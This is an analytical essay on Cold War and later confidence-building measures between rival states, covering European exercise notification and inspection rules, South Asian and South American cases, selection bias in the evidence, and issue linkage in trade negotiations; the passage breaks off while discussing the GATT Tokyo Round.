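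The agreement suited its problem unusually well because both navies risked losing ships and crews, the victim of a breach knew about it at once, and either side could retaliate in kind. Captains could therefore follow the rules without trusting the other government's wider intentions. Pedrozo adds that the Soviet navy gained prestige from dealing with the Americans as an equal, something the Soviet army did not have.

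### Notice of exercises under the Helsinki Final Act

Armies pose a harder problem, because troop movements for a large exercise look much like those for an invasion. The 35 states in the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) addressed this in three main texts, each stricter than the one before.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, from 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
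| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | Host chooses whether to invite them | Host must invite them from 17,000 troops | Host must invite them from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal | The same, plus visits to check data on forces |

The smaller neutral countries pressed for the Helsinki measures, and by Darilek's account neither superpower really welcomed them. The CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) made the measures voluntary and left governments a good deal of freedom. A government that arranged a manoeuvre at short notice was only expected to announce it at the earliest opportunity. The Soviet Union was expected to report manoeuvres only within 250 kilometres of its European borders, and the host of any exercise decided how many observers came and what they could do.

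Critics asked at the time whether an aggressor might announce an exercise, invite observers and then attack. In 1981 the Soviet Union instead used announced exercises to intimidate, holding large manoeuvres near Poland while the Solidarity trade union was challenging the communist government there. The Reagan administration complained that Moscow's notice of the largest one omitted the number of troops. But a complete notice would not have helped the Poles much, because publicising the exercise helped to frighten them.

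### Able Archer and what the measures missed

In November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The exercise took place two months after the KAL 007 shootdown and just before new American missiles were due to arrive in western Europe. KGB officers abroad were already under orders to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

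How close this came to war is still disputed. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent conflict. But in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence and concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without realising it. The historian Simon Miles, who has worked in archives of the former Soviet bloc, argues that Soviet leaders never feared an imminent attack.

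Even on the mildest reading of the 1983 scare, the existing CBMs could do almost nothing to help. Able Archer involved headquarters staff and coded messages, with few troops in the field, so it did not meet the Helsinki threshold of 25,000 troops. It would not have met the lower Stockholm threshold either, which also counted forces in the field. The hotline could not help because American leaders did not know how the exercise looked to Soviet intelligence. They learned much of this later, from a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. European CBMs dealt with the threat of a tank invasion, but the fear in 1983 was of a nuclear strike, which has quite different warning signs.

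### Inspections without a right of refusal

Two months before Able Archer, the CSCE states agreed that their next set of measures must be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and cover Soviet territory as far as the Urals. They adopted these measures in September 1986 and called them "confidence- and security-building measures", a name also used in the later Vienna texts.

The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) sets out the inspection procedure. A government that doubted whether another was keeping the rules could name an area and demand to inspect it. It had to give reasons, but a dispute over them could not delay the visit. The host had to reply within 24 hours of the request and let the inspectors into the country within 36. A team of up to four could then inspect the area for 48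 hours from the ground, the air or both, and its report went to every participating state. American officers carried out the first such inspection near Minsk in August 1987.

Inspections let a suspicious government choose where to look, including places where the host had announced nothing. Observers could only attend exercises that the host had announced, and they followed a programme that the host had written.

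The duty to admit inspectors also made a refusal more informative. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a military exercise is cover for an attack, and that a government planning one would refuse inspectors 80 per cent of the time. If visits are optional, innocent governments might refuse half the time because armies like secrecy, and a refusal would raise the estimated chance of an attack only to about 8 per cent. If innocent governments have promised to admit inspectors and refuse just 2 per cent of the time, while attackers refuse as often as before, a refusal raises the estimate to about 68 per cent.

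The Stockholm rules had limits that mattered later. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and hosts could close off sensitive sites. If an exercise was an alert, called without warning to the troops involved, the government had to report it only when it started and to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Darilek noted that a government could still use a large alert to intimidate a neighbour in a crisis.

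### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals. The American senators Sam Nunn, John Warner and Henry Jackson had proposed the idea, hoping that officers from both countries would staff the centers together around the clock. The two governments settled for separate, linked national offices, which mainly exchange the notices that other agreements require.

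This work is modest, but it means staff use the link every day, while the hotline may carry nothing of substance for years. In 1988 the two governments agreed to notify each other through the centres before test launches of long-range missiles, and in 1989 they agreed to give 14 days' notice of one major strategic bomber exercise each year. These agreements dealt with nuclear forces, which the European texts had not covered, although they would not have applied to a NATO staff exercise such as Able Archer. When Russia stopped sending notices under the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending the missile launch warnings.

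### The Vienna Document

The CSCE states adopted the Vienna Document in November 1990. It repeated the Stockholm rules and also required states to exchange detailed data on their forces every year and to let others visit units to check the data. It created a communications network and a Conflict Prevention Centre. Any state could now ask another to explain unusual military activity, and the other had to answer within 48 hours.

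Two years later, the 1992 edition lowered the notification threshold to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. By then the rules also limited each state to one exercise above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any two years. The OSCE, which grew out of the CSCE, reissued the document in 1994, 1999 and 2011. The 2011 edition is the latest, and its threshold is still 9,000 troops.

### Did the measures cause the change or follow it?

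Supporters of the European CBMs argue that these measures reduced the chance of a surprise attack and prepared the way for the arms reductions at the end of the Cold War.

The argument that notice and inspection deter surprise attack is good, but there is little evidence to support it. Darilek argues that an attacker who followed the rules would slow its preparations and risk discovery, while one who broke them would lose surprise. Sceptics in the 1980s replied that an attacker could prepare during its announced exercises, sit through a few inspections and still strike. Nobody can show which side was right, because there is no known case from those years of a government that planned such an attack and gave it up for fear of inspectors. Western fear of a surprise attack did fall, but mainly after Gorbachev's troop cuts and the collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe.

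Krepon credits CBMs with making formal arms reduction agreements easier to negotiate. The mandatory inspections of 1986 came a little over a year before the INF Treaty, which relied on far more intrusive inspections. Darilek is more doubtful, arguing that political revolutions in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe led to the 1990 treaty cutting conventional forces in Europe, and that the Helsinki and Stockholm texts had little to do with those revolutions.

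The timetable of the Stockholm talks supports his view of the cause. According to the State Department, the delegations spent their first 18 months arguing over whether to adopt concrete measures. Serious drafting began in late 1985, around the time of the first Reagan-Gorbachev summit. Agreement looked likely only when Moscow accepted inspections in late summer 1986.

But the same timetable shows that the earlier talks gave negotiators a worked-out text, so they could finish within months when Soviet policy changed. NATO's proposals, presented in January 1984, a week after the conference opened, already included inspections and 45 days' notice, close to the 42 days that everyone eventually accepted. Darilek also credits CBM talks with continuing through the early 1980s, when most other arms control had stalled. On this evidence, the measures probably helped governments act sooner on the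 political change, but did not produce it.

CBMs were not always easier to agree on than force cuts. NATO wanted the 1990 treaty to include constraint measures, such as storing tanks under monitoring and giving 42 days' notice before calling up large numbers of reservists. Negotiators dropped these measures and agreed to cut forces instead, partly because time was short and the Soviet threat was fading. Darilek also thinks officials preferred having fewer troops to limits on how they could use them.

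### How the European system broke down

The exemption for alerts became more important after the Cold War. In February 2014, as Russian forces moved to seize Crimea, President Putin ordered a surprise readiness check of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The Vienna Document did not require advance notice of the check. Even the PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, suggested that Russia could make such checks more transparent and open its major exercises fully to observers.

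Governments could also stay below the thresholds by dividing an exercise. The rules count troops in a single activity under a single operational command, and the host decides what that includes. For the 2017 Zapad exercise, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers from every participating state. Western estimates were several times higher because they included drills held elsewhere in Russia at the same time. A lower threshold would not have solved this, because a host can divide an exercise into even smaller parts.

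Attempts to close these gaps failed. In *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), the German Federal Foreign Office blames Russia for blocking every update since 2016, including a package that Germany and 33 other states proposed in 2019. Russia said it would not negotiate new measures while NATO was trying to contain it.

In spring 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine and in Crimea. Ukraine used the procedure for unusual military activity to ask why. Russia said it had nothing to explain and stayed away from the meeting that followed. It began withdrawing some troops in late April, but the build-up resumed that autumn.

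Russia suspended its participation in the Vienna Document in January 2022, citing the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the *Vienna Document* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, Russia refused a Latvian request to inspect that month, and Latvia's defence minister called the refusal suspicious. On 10 February the three Baltic states asked Belarus about the Russian forces exercising on its territory. Ukraine sent Russia a new request the next day and received no explanation within the 48-hour deadline. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

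The German Foreign Office dates Russia's permanent withdrawal from the document's procedures to March 2022. Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of the Russian delegation in Vienna, confirmed in a letter in January 2023 that Russia would not supply that year's data on its armed forces, according to Mamul.am.

### Is a refusal a useful warning?

Defenders of the Vienna Document can reply that it partly worked in 2022. Darilek had already argued that an attacker would alert the defender by turning inspectors away. Krepon likewise suggested that states should raise their alert level when a neighbour ignores agreed guidelines. Russia gave no explanation because it had no innocent one, and governments that concluded it was preparing to attack were right.

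The warning was weaker than this suggests. Russia had also declined to explain itself in April 2021, and no invasion followed. The pandemic gave it an excuse that a government with no plans to invade might have used too. As in the earlier example, each refusal is less informative when harmless refusals are more common.

Governments also had better evidence. American satellites had followed the build-up for months, and Washington was openly predicting an invasion. French and German officials saw many of the same troops but doubted that Putin intended to attack, and an unanswered letter was unlikely to change their minds. The refusals probably mattered more as a public record, since they made it harder for Moscow to present the build-up as routine training.

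The Vienna Document remains formally in force in 2026 as a political commitment by all 57 OSCE states, but Russia does not apply it. The German Foreign Office reported in December 2025 that Armenia and Azerbaijan were applying it only in part, while inspections and visits continued in large numbers elsewhere. Most of these now take place between countries that have little reason to fear each other. Graef (2025) proposes new OSCE talks on CBMs in 2025 and 2026 to reassess the rules on notifying and observing military exercises. He also wants OSCE states to prepare to monitor a future ceasefire in Ukraine.

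## What happened when other rivals adopted them?

India and Pakistan, India and China, and Argentina and Brazil all adopted CBMs late in the twentieth century, with different results. India and Pakistan still exchange lists of their nuclear sites every January, although they fought in May 2025. India and China avoided deaths on their disputed border for decades, until 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died in a clash in 2020. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants and no longer treat each other as military rivals.

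### India and Pakistan

After their 1971 war, India and Pakistan set up a hotline between the officers who direct each army's operations. Most of their later CBMs also followed a crisis. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) trace two agreements of April 1991 to an Indian exercise in 1986–87 that put more than 500,000 troops in the field, and to troop movements during the 1990 Kashmir crisis. One agreement bars combat aircraft from flying within 10 kilometres of the other country's airspace. Under the other, each country must give notice of large exercises and should not point the main force in an exercise towards the other side.

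In December 1988 India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Pakistan had feared an Indian raid on its enrichment plant at Kahuta, like Israel's raid on an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Every 1 January since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities' locations. Neither can check that the other's list is complete, and each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first one.

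Under a 2005 agreement, India and Pakistan must give each other at least 72 hours' notice of any five-day period in which they plan to test a ballistic missile. They may not launch from within 40 kilometres of the border or the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and the missile must not land within 75 kilometres of either. Alberque and colleagues point out that the agreement omits cruise missiles and allows several launches in one period, which could let a country hide an attack among the tests. Officials they interviewed in both countries complained that the other side had failed to announce some tests.

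Rivals may find such notices worth sending even if they would like to exploit each other. Ling (2012), in *Confidence-building measures*, models notification as a trade-off between the gain from exploiting the other side and the harm from an accident. Suppose an unannounced test has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a conflict by mistake. Giving notice is then the better choice if the government would lose more than 1,000 times as much from the conflict as it would gain from keeping the test secret. Two nuclear-armed neighbours could easily face losses that large, while two states that could do each other little harm might not.

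On 9 March 2022, India mistakenly fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody. According to Alberque and colleagues, India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still believe it was deliberate. Pakistan chose not to retaliate, but the CBMs did little to help it decide. The missile-test agreement did not apply, and the hotlines could not clear up the misunderstanding unless India used them.

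The fighting of May 2025 was a harder test. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and launched strikes on 7 May, and the two sides exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire for four days. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls this the worst direct military violence between them since the Kargil War of 1999. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*, India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time. They included the BrahMos, so a stray BrahMos like the one in 2022 would have been much harder to recognise as an accident.

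Several of the measures survived:

- **The military hotline.** The two operations chiefs spoke over it on 10 May before the announcement that hostilities would stop, as Singh (2025) reported in the Hindustan Times. Days later their offices agreed to continue measures to lower the alert level, according to ThePrint's *India, Pakistan DGMOs agree to extend measures aimed at reducing border tensions* (2025).
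- **The nuclear lists.** The two countries exchanged them on 1 January 2026, as Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed that day. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counts this as the 35th exchange in a row.
- **Prisoner lists.** Under a separate agreement of 2008, the governments exchange lists of the civilians and fishermen they hold. Deccan Chronicle's *India, Pakistan Exchange Prisoner Lists* (2026) reports that they did so again on 1 July 2026.

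The ceasefire along the Line of Control, which the operations chiefs had renewed in 2021, broke down within days of the Pahalgam attack. The notices of missile tests are harder to trace because the foreign ministries exchange them privately.

There is no public evidence that either side struck a facility covered by the 1988 agreement. But India hit air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 yearbook, as summarised in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). The agreement bars attacks on places such as reactors and fuel plants, but not on the bases that a nuclear-armed government might worry about most in a war.

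The lists had also survived the crises of 1999, 2001–02 and 2019, as South Asian Voices (2025) noted shortly before the fighting. One reason may be that suspending them would do little to punish the other side. After the Pahalgam attack, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the use of shared rivers and matters a great deal to Pakistani farmers. Withholding a list of coordinates would have hurt Pakistan much less.

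Experts disagree about how much these measures contribute to peace. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) draws on earlier research that lists CBMs among four mechanisms that have helped India and Pakistan step back from past crises. Shrikhande (2026), writing about the two navies, thinks CBMs are fragile and that political motives influence governments much more. The events of 2025 mostly support Shrikhande. The hotline helped the operations chiefs arrange a halt, but American officials were also pressing both governments to stop, and none of the measures prevented the attack or India's response.

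Fear of escalation does not always make a government cautious. Husain Haqqani, a former Pakistani ambassador to Washington, argues in the BBC's *One year after India-Pakistan conflict, ceasefire holds* that Pakistan escalates quickly so that the threat of nuclear war will bring in other countries. A government with that strategy still wants to avoid an accidental war, but it also benefits from appearing close to war.

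### India and China

China defeated India in a border war in 1962. Since then a Line of Actual Control has separated their forces, but the two armies disagree about where much of it runs. In 1993 the two governments agreed to respect the line and keep few troops near it. An agreement in 1996 required both sides to give notice of exercises near the line involving more than about 5,000 troops and to avoid those involving more than about 15,000. It also banned firing guns or setting off explosives within two kilometres of the line.

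The governments left the hardest questions for later. They were supposed to set ceilings on troops and heavy weapons but never agreed on the numbers. They were also supposed to exchange maps showing where each thought the line lay, but did so only for the middle sector, the least contested. In the 1996 text, they acknowledged that some of its provisions depended on a common understanding of the line. Without one, a patrol that India considered routine could look like an incursion to China, or vice versa.

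The border was still fairly peaceful. Standoffs in 2013, 2014 and 2017 ended through talks, without deaths. The agreements cannot be the only reason, because the last fatal shooting had been in 1975, 18 years before the first agreement.

In spring 2020 China moved large forces up to the western end of the line, in Ladakh. India said this broke the agreements, while China accused Indian troops of crossing the line. On 15 June, during what was meant to be a mutual withdrawal, soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley. India lost 20 men, and China later acknowledged four deaths.

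India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that the Indian soldiers were carrying firearms but did not use them because of the border agreements. That is unusually good evidence for a CBM, because the soldiers obeyed the ban on using firearms while men were dying around them. Breaking that ban would also have been more obvious than breaking the other rules, since everyone nearby hears a gunshot. The limits on troops and the promise to respect the line had already failed. The ban may even have made brawls more likely, if commanders thought they could push a patrol back without starting a war.

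The ban weakened afterwards. The Indian army allowed its commanders to authorise the use of firearms in exceptional circumstances, and later that summer soldiers fired warning shots along the line.

Since then India and China have relied more on arrangements for particular places. Between July 2020 and September 2022 they separated their troops at several points in Ladakh and created buffer zones that neither side patrols. In October 2024 they agreed on how to resume patrols at the last two friction points there, Depsang and Demchok. In August 2025 they agreed to explore settling some parts of the boundary early. A buffer zone is easier to monitor than a promise to respect an undefined line, but it can stop soldiers from reaching ground they used to patrol. The withdrawals of 2020–24 left tens of thousands of extra troops in the wider border region.

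According to Alberque and colleagues, China also gives India no advance notice of missile launches, either directly or through the international code of conduct on ballistic missiles. So India has a missile-test agreement with Pakistan but not with China, Pakistan's more powerful ally.

### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil had military governments and nuclear programmes that were only partly open to international inspectors. Both refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each worried that the other might build a bomb. They had no serious territorial dispute.

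Relations between Argentina and Brazil began to improve before either country opened a nuclear site to visitors. In 1979 they settled a dispute with Paraguay over dams on the Paraná river. In 1980 their military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Civilians took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the new presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, soon set up a joint working group on nuclear policy.

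Visits to sensitive sites followed. In 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, an enrichment plant that Argentina had kept secret until 1983. Later that year, Sarney told Alfonsín that Brazil had also learned to enrich uranium before he announced it publicly. In 1988 he invited Alfonsín to the opening of a Brazilian enrichment plant. These visits were friendly gestures, but a president on a guided tour cannot measure how much uranium a plant has produced or find out what is happening elsewhere. Brazil's armed forces had a secret nuclear programme throughout this period, including a deep shaft at an air force base that seemed suitable for a nuclear test. Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed the shaft in 1990.

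Argentina and Brazil replaced courtesy visits with inspections in 1991, when they renounced nuclear weapons in a treaty and created a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The agency keeps accounts of the nuclear material in both countries, and inspectors from each country check the other's plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects under a four-party agreement signed in December 1991. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

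No military crisis has tested the nuclear inspections between Argentina and Brazil. The closest they came to a test was in 2004, when Brazil restricted what international inspectors could see of the centrifuges at its Resende plant. This led to a dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Argentina did not respond by reviving its own weapons option. Inspections have continued through bitter trade disputes and open hostility between Presidents Milei and Lula.

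It is hard to tell how much the measures helped end the rivalry, because so much else was changing. Dembinski (2009), in *Managing Rivalries*, argues that peace between democracies comes from the institutions they build together. ABACC fits that argument, since two elected governments created it. But military governments had started the cooperation, and Brazil's secret programme continued for five years after civilian rule returned. Civilian rule probably mattered most once presidents had enough authority to control their armed forces.

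Both countries also had economic reasons to end the rivalry. They had large foreign debts and wanted access to foreign technology, and a nuclear race would have worsened the debts and made the technology harder to get. They launched an economic integration programme in 1986 and founded the Mercosur trade bloc with Paraguay and Uruguay in 1991, the same year they created ABACC. Most likely, politics and economics ended the rivalry, while the early visits made it easier for each president to defend restraint at home. ABACC then made it difficult for a later government to restart a weapons programme unnoticed.

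### The conditions compared

Four conditions might explain why CBMs hold: both sides fear accidents, neither is trying to change the status quo by force, each can see whether the other complies, and the signing governments control the forces concerned.

| | India and Pakistan | India and China | Argentina and Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fear accidents | Yes, especially nuclear ones | Yes, especially gunfire | Only slightly; accidental war was unlikely |
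| Neither seeks to change the status quo by force | No, in Kashmir | Disputed; each accuses the other of moving the line | Yes |
| Compliance can be seen | Partly; each side receives a list but cannot check it | Gunfire, yes; respect for an undefined line, no | Poorly during the early visits, well under ABACC |
| Signatories control the forces | Not fully | Largely | Not fully in Brazil until about 1990 |
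| Result | Narrow measures survived; fighting recurred | Firearms rule held at Galwan; other limits failed | Rivalry ended |

The rivals' attitudes to the status quo match the results best. Neither Argentina nor Brazil wanted to move a border, and theirs is the only one of the three rivalries that ended. India and China tried to preserve the status quo but had never managed to define it. *Status Quo Constancy and Conventional Arms Control* finds a similar pattern in agreements on conventional forces, which often preserve an existing military balance or create a demilitarised zone that reflects where the armies already stand.

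The fear of accidents helps explain why narrow measures survive in a bad relationship, but it does not reliably predict whether the relationship will improve. India and Pakistan have feared a nuclear accident for decades and still fight, while Argentina and Brazil made peace without much danger of an accidental war.

Governments sign CBMs as if they control the forces involved, so it is easy to overlook whether they do. In February 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan met in Lahore, where their governments agreed to work on new nuclear CBMs. Pakistani troops were already crossing the Line of Control near Kargil, and war began there that spring. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later said his generals had not told him about the operation, but the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, denied this. Militant groups create a similar problem because they don't sign the agreements, yet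 India holds Pakistan responsible for their attacks whether or not Pakistani officials ordered them.

Compliance also does little to reassure a rival that cannot check it. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly promised never to develop, produce or acquire chemical weapons. Five years later, after joining the global ban on these weapons, India declared that it had a stockpile.

Three pairs of rivals are too few to establish which condition matters most, particularly since the conditions tend to occur together. Governments that accept the status quo, for instance, find it easier to open their sites to inspection. The reasoning may also be circular, because observers often wait until a government has broken an agreement before deciding that it wanted to change the status quo.

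### The selection problem

Governments that accept the status quo might have stayed at peace without any CBMs. A paper from the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung quotes an old observation that arms control is relevant only at a certain level of tension, since it is impossible above that level and unnecessary below it. States do not adopt CBMs at random, so comparing states with and without them can be very misleading.

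Suppose relations are improving between 50 pairs of rivals, which each have a 10 per cent chance of fighting in the next decade, and getting worse between another 50, which each have a 40 per cent chance. If 40 of the improving pairs and 10 of the worsening ones adopt CBMs, the pairs with CBMs will fight less than half as often as the pairs without them, even if CBMs have no effect.

The bias can also make CBMs look less effective than they are. Suppose CBMs reduce the risk of fighting by a quarter, but the rivals that adopt them are mainly those whose relations are worsening, as India and Pakistan did after their scares. Pairs with CBMs will then fight more often than pairs without them, even though the measures work.

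| | CBMs have no effect; mostly improving pairs adopt them | CBMs cut the risk by a quarter; mostly worsening pairs adopt them |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with CBMs that fight | 16% | 25.5% |
| Pairs without CBMs that fight | 34% | 16% |

A researcher would need to know how dangerous each relationship was before the measures began, which is hard to observe. In *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, Bonin (2016) argues that nuclear rivals' willingness to accept arms control depends on the military balance, their hostility and how similarly they think about nuclear weapons. All of these could also directly affect the chance of war.

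In *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, the largest collection of data on the subject, Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues identified 303 CBMs among 125 pairs of rivals between 1945 and 2006. They rated each from 1 to 5 according to how much of a burden joining should place on a government, on the theory that signals carrying heavier burdens are more convincing. The India-China border agreement, which they date to 1991, scores 1, the Incidents at Sea Agreement scores 3, and the Argentine-Brazilian treaty of 1991 scores 4. These scores seem to fit what happened later, but they measure the effect the researchers expected from each text rather than its actual effect.

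The dataset also defines CBMs very broadly, counting NATO and the treaty banning anti-personnel mines among them. It mostly does not record when states stopped observing an agreement, so a measure both governments had abandoned could still count as active. Bernauer and colleagues assume this makes little difference. They also say rivals have more reason than other states to adopt CBMs, which is the second kind of bias in the example.

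Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, addresses the selection problem more directly. She studies how long peace lasts after a war ends, controlling for factors that make renewed fighting more or less likely, such as how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was and how strong each side was. Peace still lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long it lasted.

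This is the best statistical evidence that the content of an agreement matters. It only partly supports CBMs, because outside guarantees and peacekeepers do much more than make a rival's conduct easier to interpret. Statistical controls also cannot capture everything leaders knew about each other, and leaders who privately wanted peace may have been more willing to accept strong terms.

Researchers disagree about whether measures should be narrow. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, studied 43 arms control negotiations and agreements and concluded that agreements last longer when they contain a wide range of terms, including CBMs. Her main example of durability was the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, from which Russia withdrew in 2023. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements on missile notices have lasted, while broader and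 more intrusive schemes have tended to fail. The India-Pakistan record fits their view better, although a measure may last because it requires so little of either side.

The cases provide some evidence missing from the statistics because they show what people did when a rule was inconvenient. The restraint with firearms at Galwan is hard to explain by improving relations, since relations were at their worst in decades. Fear of a wider war might have produced the same restraint without any agreement, but the agreement had given both armies the same clear rule in advance.

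## How does adding an issue make a deal possible?

In negotiation linkage, each government gives way on the issue it cares less about and gets its way on the one it cares more about. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, contrasted such exchanges with most of the well-known linkage proposals of their day. In those proposals, a government with a strong position on one issue seemed to be trying to use it to win on others.

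Suppose country A exports food and country B exports cars. B could open its food market (issue X), which is worth +5 to A and −2 to B compared with leaving things as they are. A could open its car market (issue Y), which is worth −3 to A and +6 to B. B also wants A to adopt stricter patent rules (issue Z), which is worth −4 to A and +3 to B.

| Proposal | Value to A | Value to B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
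| X alone | +5 | −2 | B vetoes it |
| Y alone | −3 | +6 | A vetoes it |
| X and Y | +2 | +4 | Both accept |
| X, Y and Z | −2 | +7 | A vetoes it |

Adding Y to X creates a deal, and adding Z destroys it. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treats the list of issues as something negotiators can choose and shows that adding or removing issues can create, enlarge or eliminate the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. In this example, dropping the patent rules also raises the total gain from 5 to 6, because A would lose more from them than B would gain.

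In 2013, trade ministers reached a deal by dropping issues. The Doha Round of world trade talks began in 2001 as a single package and had been deadlocked for years. At a meeting in Bali, the ministers agreed on a small set of items, mainly simpler customs procedures, without waiting for agreement on the rest.

Linkage can also help when an issue is hard to split. Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, gives the example of an island too small to divide into two viable parts. He supposes that each state values the whole of a disputed asset at 1 but half of it at only ¼. Two states that dispute two such islands would each get ½ in total if they divided both, but 1 if each took a whole island. Urpelainen cites James Fearon's argument that indivisible territory is a poor explanation for war, since states should do better by compensating the loser on another issue than by fighting.

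### Why governments rarely pay each other

A and B could settle X and Y with money instead of a package. A could pay B any sum between 2 and 5 to open its food market, and B could pay A any sum between 3 and 6 to open its car market. Urpelainen calls a direct side payment a particularly straightforward kind of linkage.

Governments seldom do this, partly because it looks bad. Voters may accept more imports in return for access to a foreign market, but a payment to a foreign government can look like tribute. Such payments may also encourage other countries to raise objections in the hope of being paid to drop them. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year so that it could keep subsidising American cotton farmers, after Brazil won a trade case against the subsidies. Many trade experts criticised the arrangement, although both governments evidently preferred it to the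 trade retaliation Brazil was entitled to impose.

Trading policies also gives particular groups a reason to support the deal. If A opens its car market, B's carmakers will lobby for the whole package, including the part that hurts B's farmers. A payment into B's treasury might benefit the country just as much, but no industry would have a similar stake in it.

Money works better when the parties have no suitable second issue, or when the available issues are the wrong size. Suppose the patent rules were worth 5 to B instead of 3. Including them would increase the total gain, but A would still veto the three-issue package. B could pay A between 4 and 5 to accept them. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, richer countries pay into a fund that helps developing countries replace the banned chemicals. The developing countries needed to buy new equipment, and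 a concession on another policy would not have paid for it.

### Bargaining at home and abroad

The example treats each country as a single decision-maker, but a leader also has to get the deal accepted at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this a two-level game. The leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at another. Putnam calls all the agreements that would win enough support at home a country's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

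A large win-set makes agreement more likely, but it also weakens the negotiator, because the other side knows the negotiator can concede more. When the United States negotiated the Panama Canal Treaty, its Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result.

Linkage can enlarge a win-set without changing what anyone wants. Suppose 55 of 100 legislators oppose ending price controls on oil, but ten of them would support it in return for more jobs in export industries. The legislature cannot make foreigners buy more exports. If another government agrees to stimulate its economy in exchange for an end to the controls, the jobs become available and the measure passes with 55 votes. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage.

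His main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to end controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. Within each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, publicly resisted a stimulus he privately favoured, because he would have struggled to get it past his finance ministry and coalition partners without the summit.

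Germany and Japan carried out their promises more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. He could have kept the benefits without acting on oil prices, but the governments fulfilled almost the whole package. Putnam concludes that they would very probably not have made the same changes without the agreement, though he concedes this is harder to prove. Economists have disagreed about whether the policies were wise.

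A package that benefits a country as a whole still leaves some of its citizens worse off. Mayer observes in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations* that the toughest bargaining is therefore often within nations. He studies internal side payments, which a government uses to compensate domestic groups that would otherwise block a deal. Voters may accept these more easily than payments to foreigners, since the money stays in the country.

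### Farm protection in trade talks

Christina Davis, a political scientist, applies this reasoning to farm trade. Farmers in Japan and Europe have lobbied fiercely against foreign food. In talks about beef alone, they have a lot to lose, while few other industries have reason to oppose them. When the same talks also cover manufactured goods, carmakers and other exporters may need a farm agreement to get an agreement on their own products. Davis argues that they will then lobby for the farm agreement.

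This works only if exporters believe the link is real. If they expect to get lower tariffs abroad whatever happens to agriculture, they have no reason to oppose the farmers. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, argues that the rules of a negotiation can make the link credible, especially if governments then act on them. She compares two rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the system that preceded the World Trade Organization.

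Both rounds were meant to produce a single package, but the Tokyo Round of 1973–79 ended with ten agreements from which governments could choose. Schoppa, in *Agricultural Trade*, says the round treated agriculture as a side issue. The United States claimed to need farm reform but did not offer to reduce its own farm protection. Europe refused to change its farm policy, and Japan kept quotas on goods from rice to canned pineapples.

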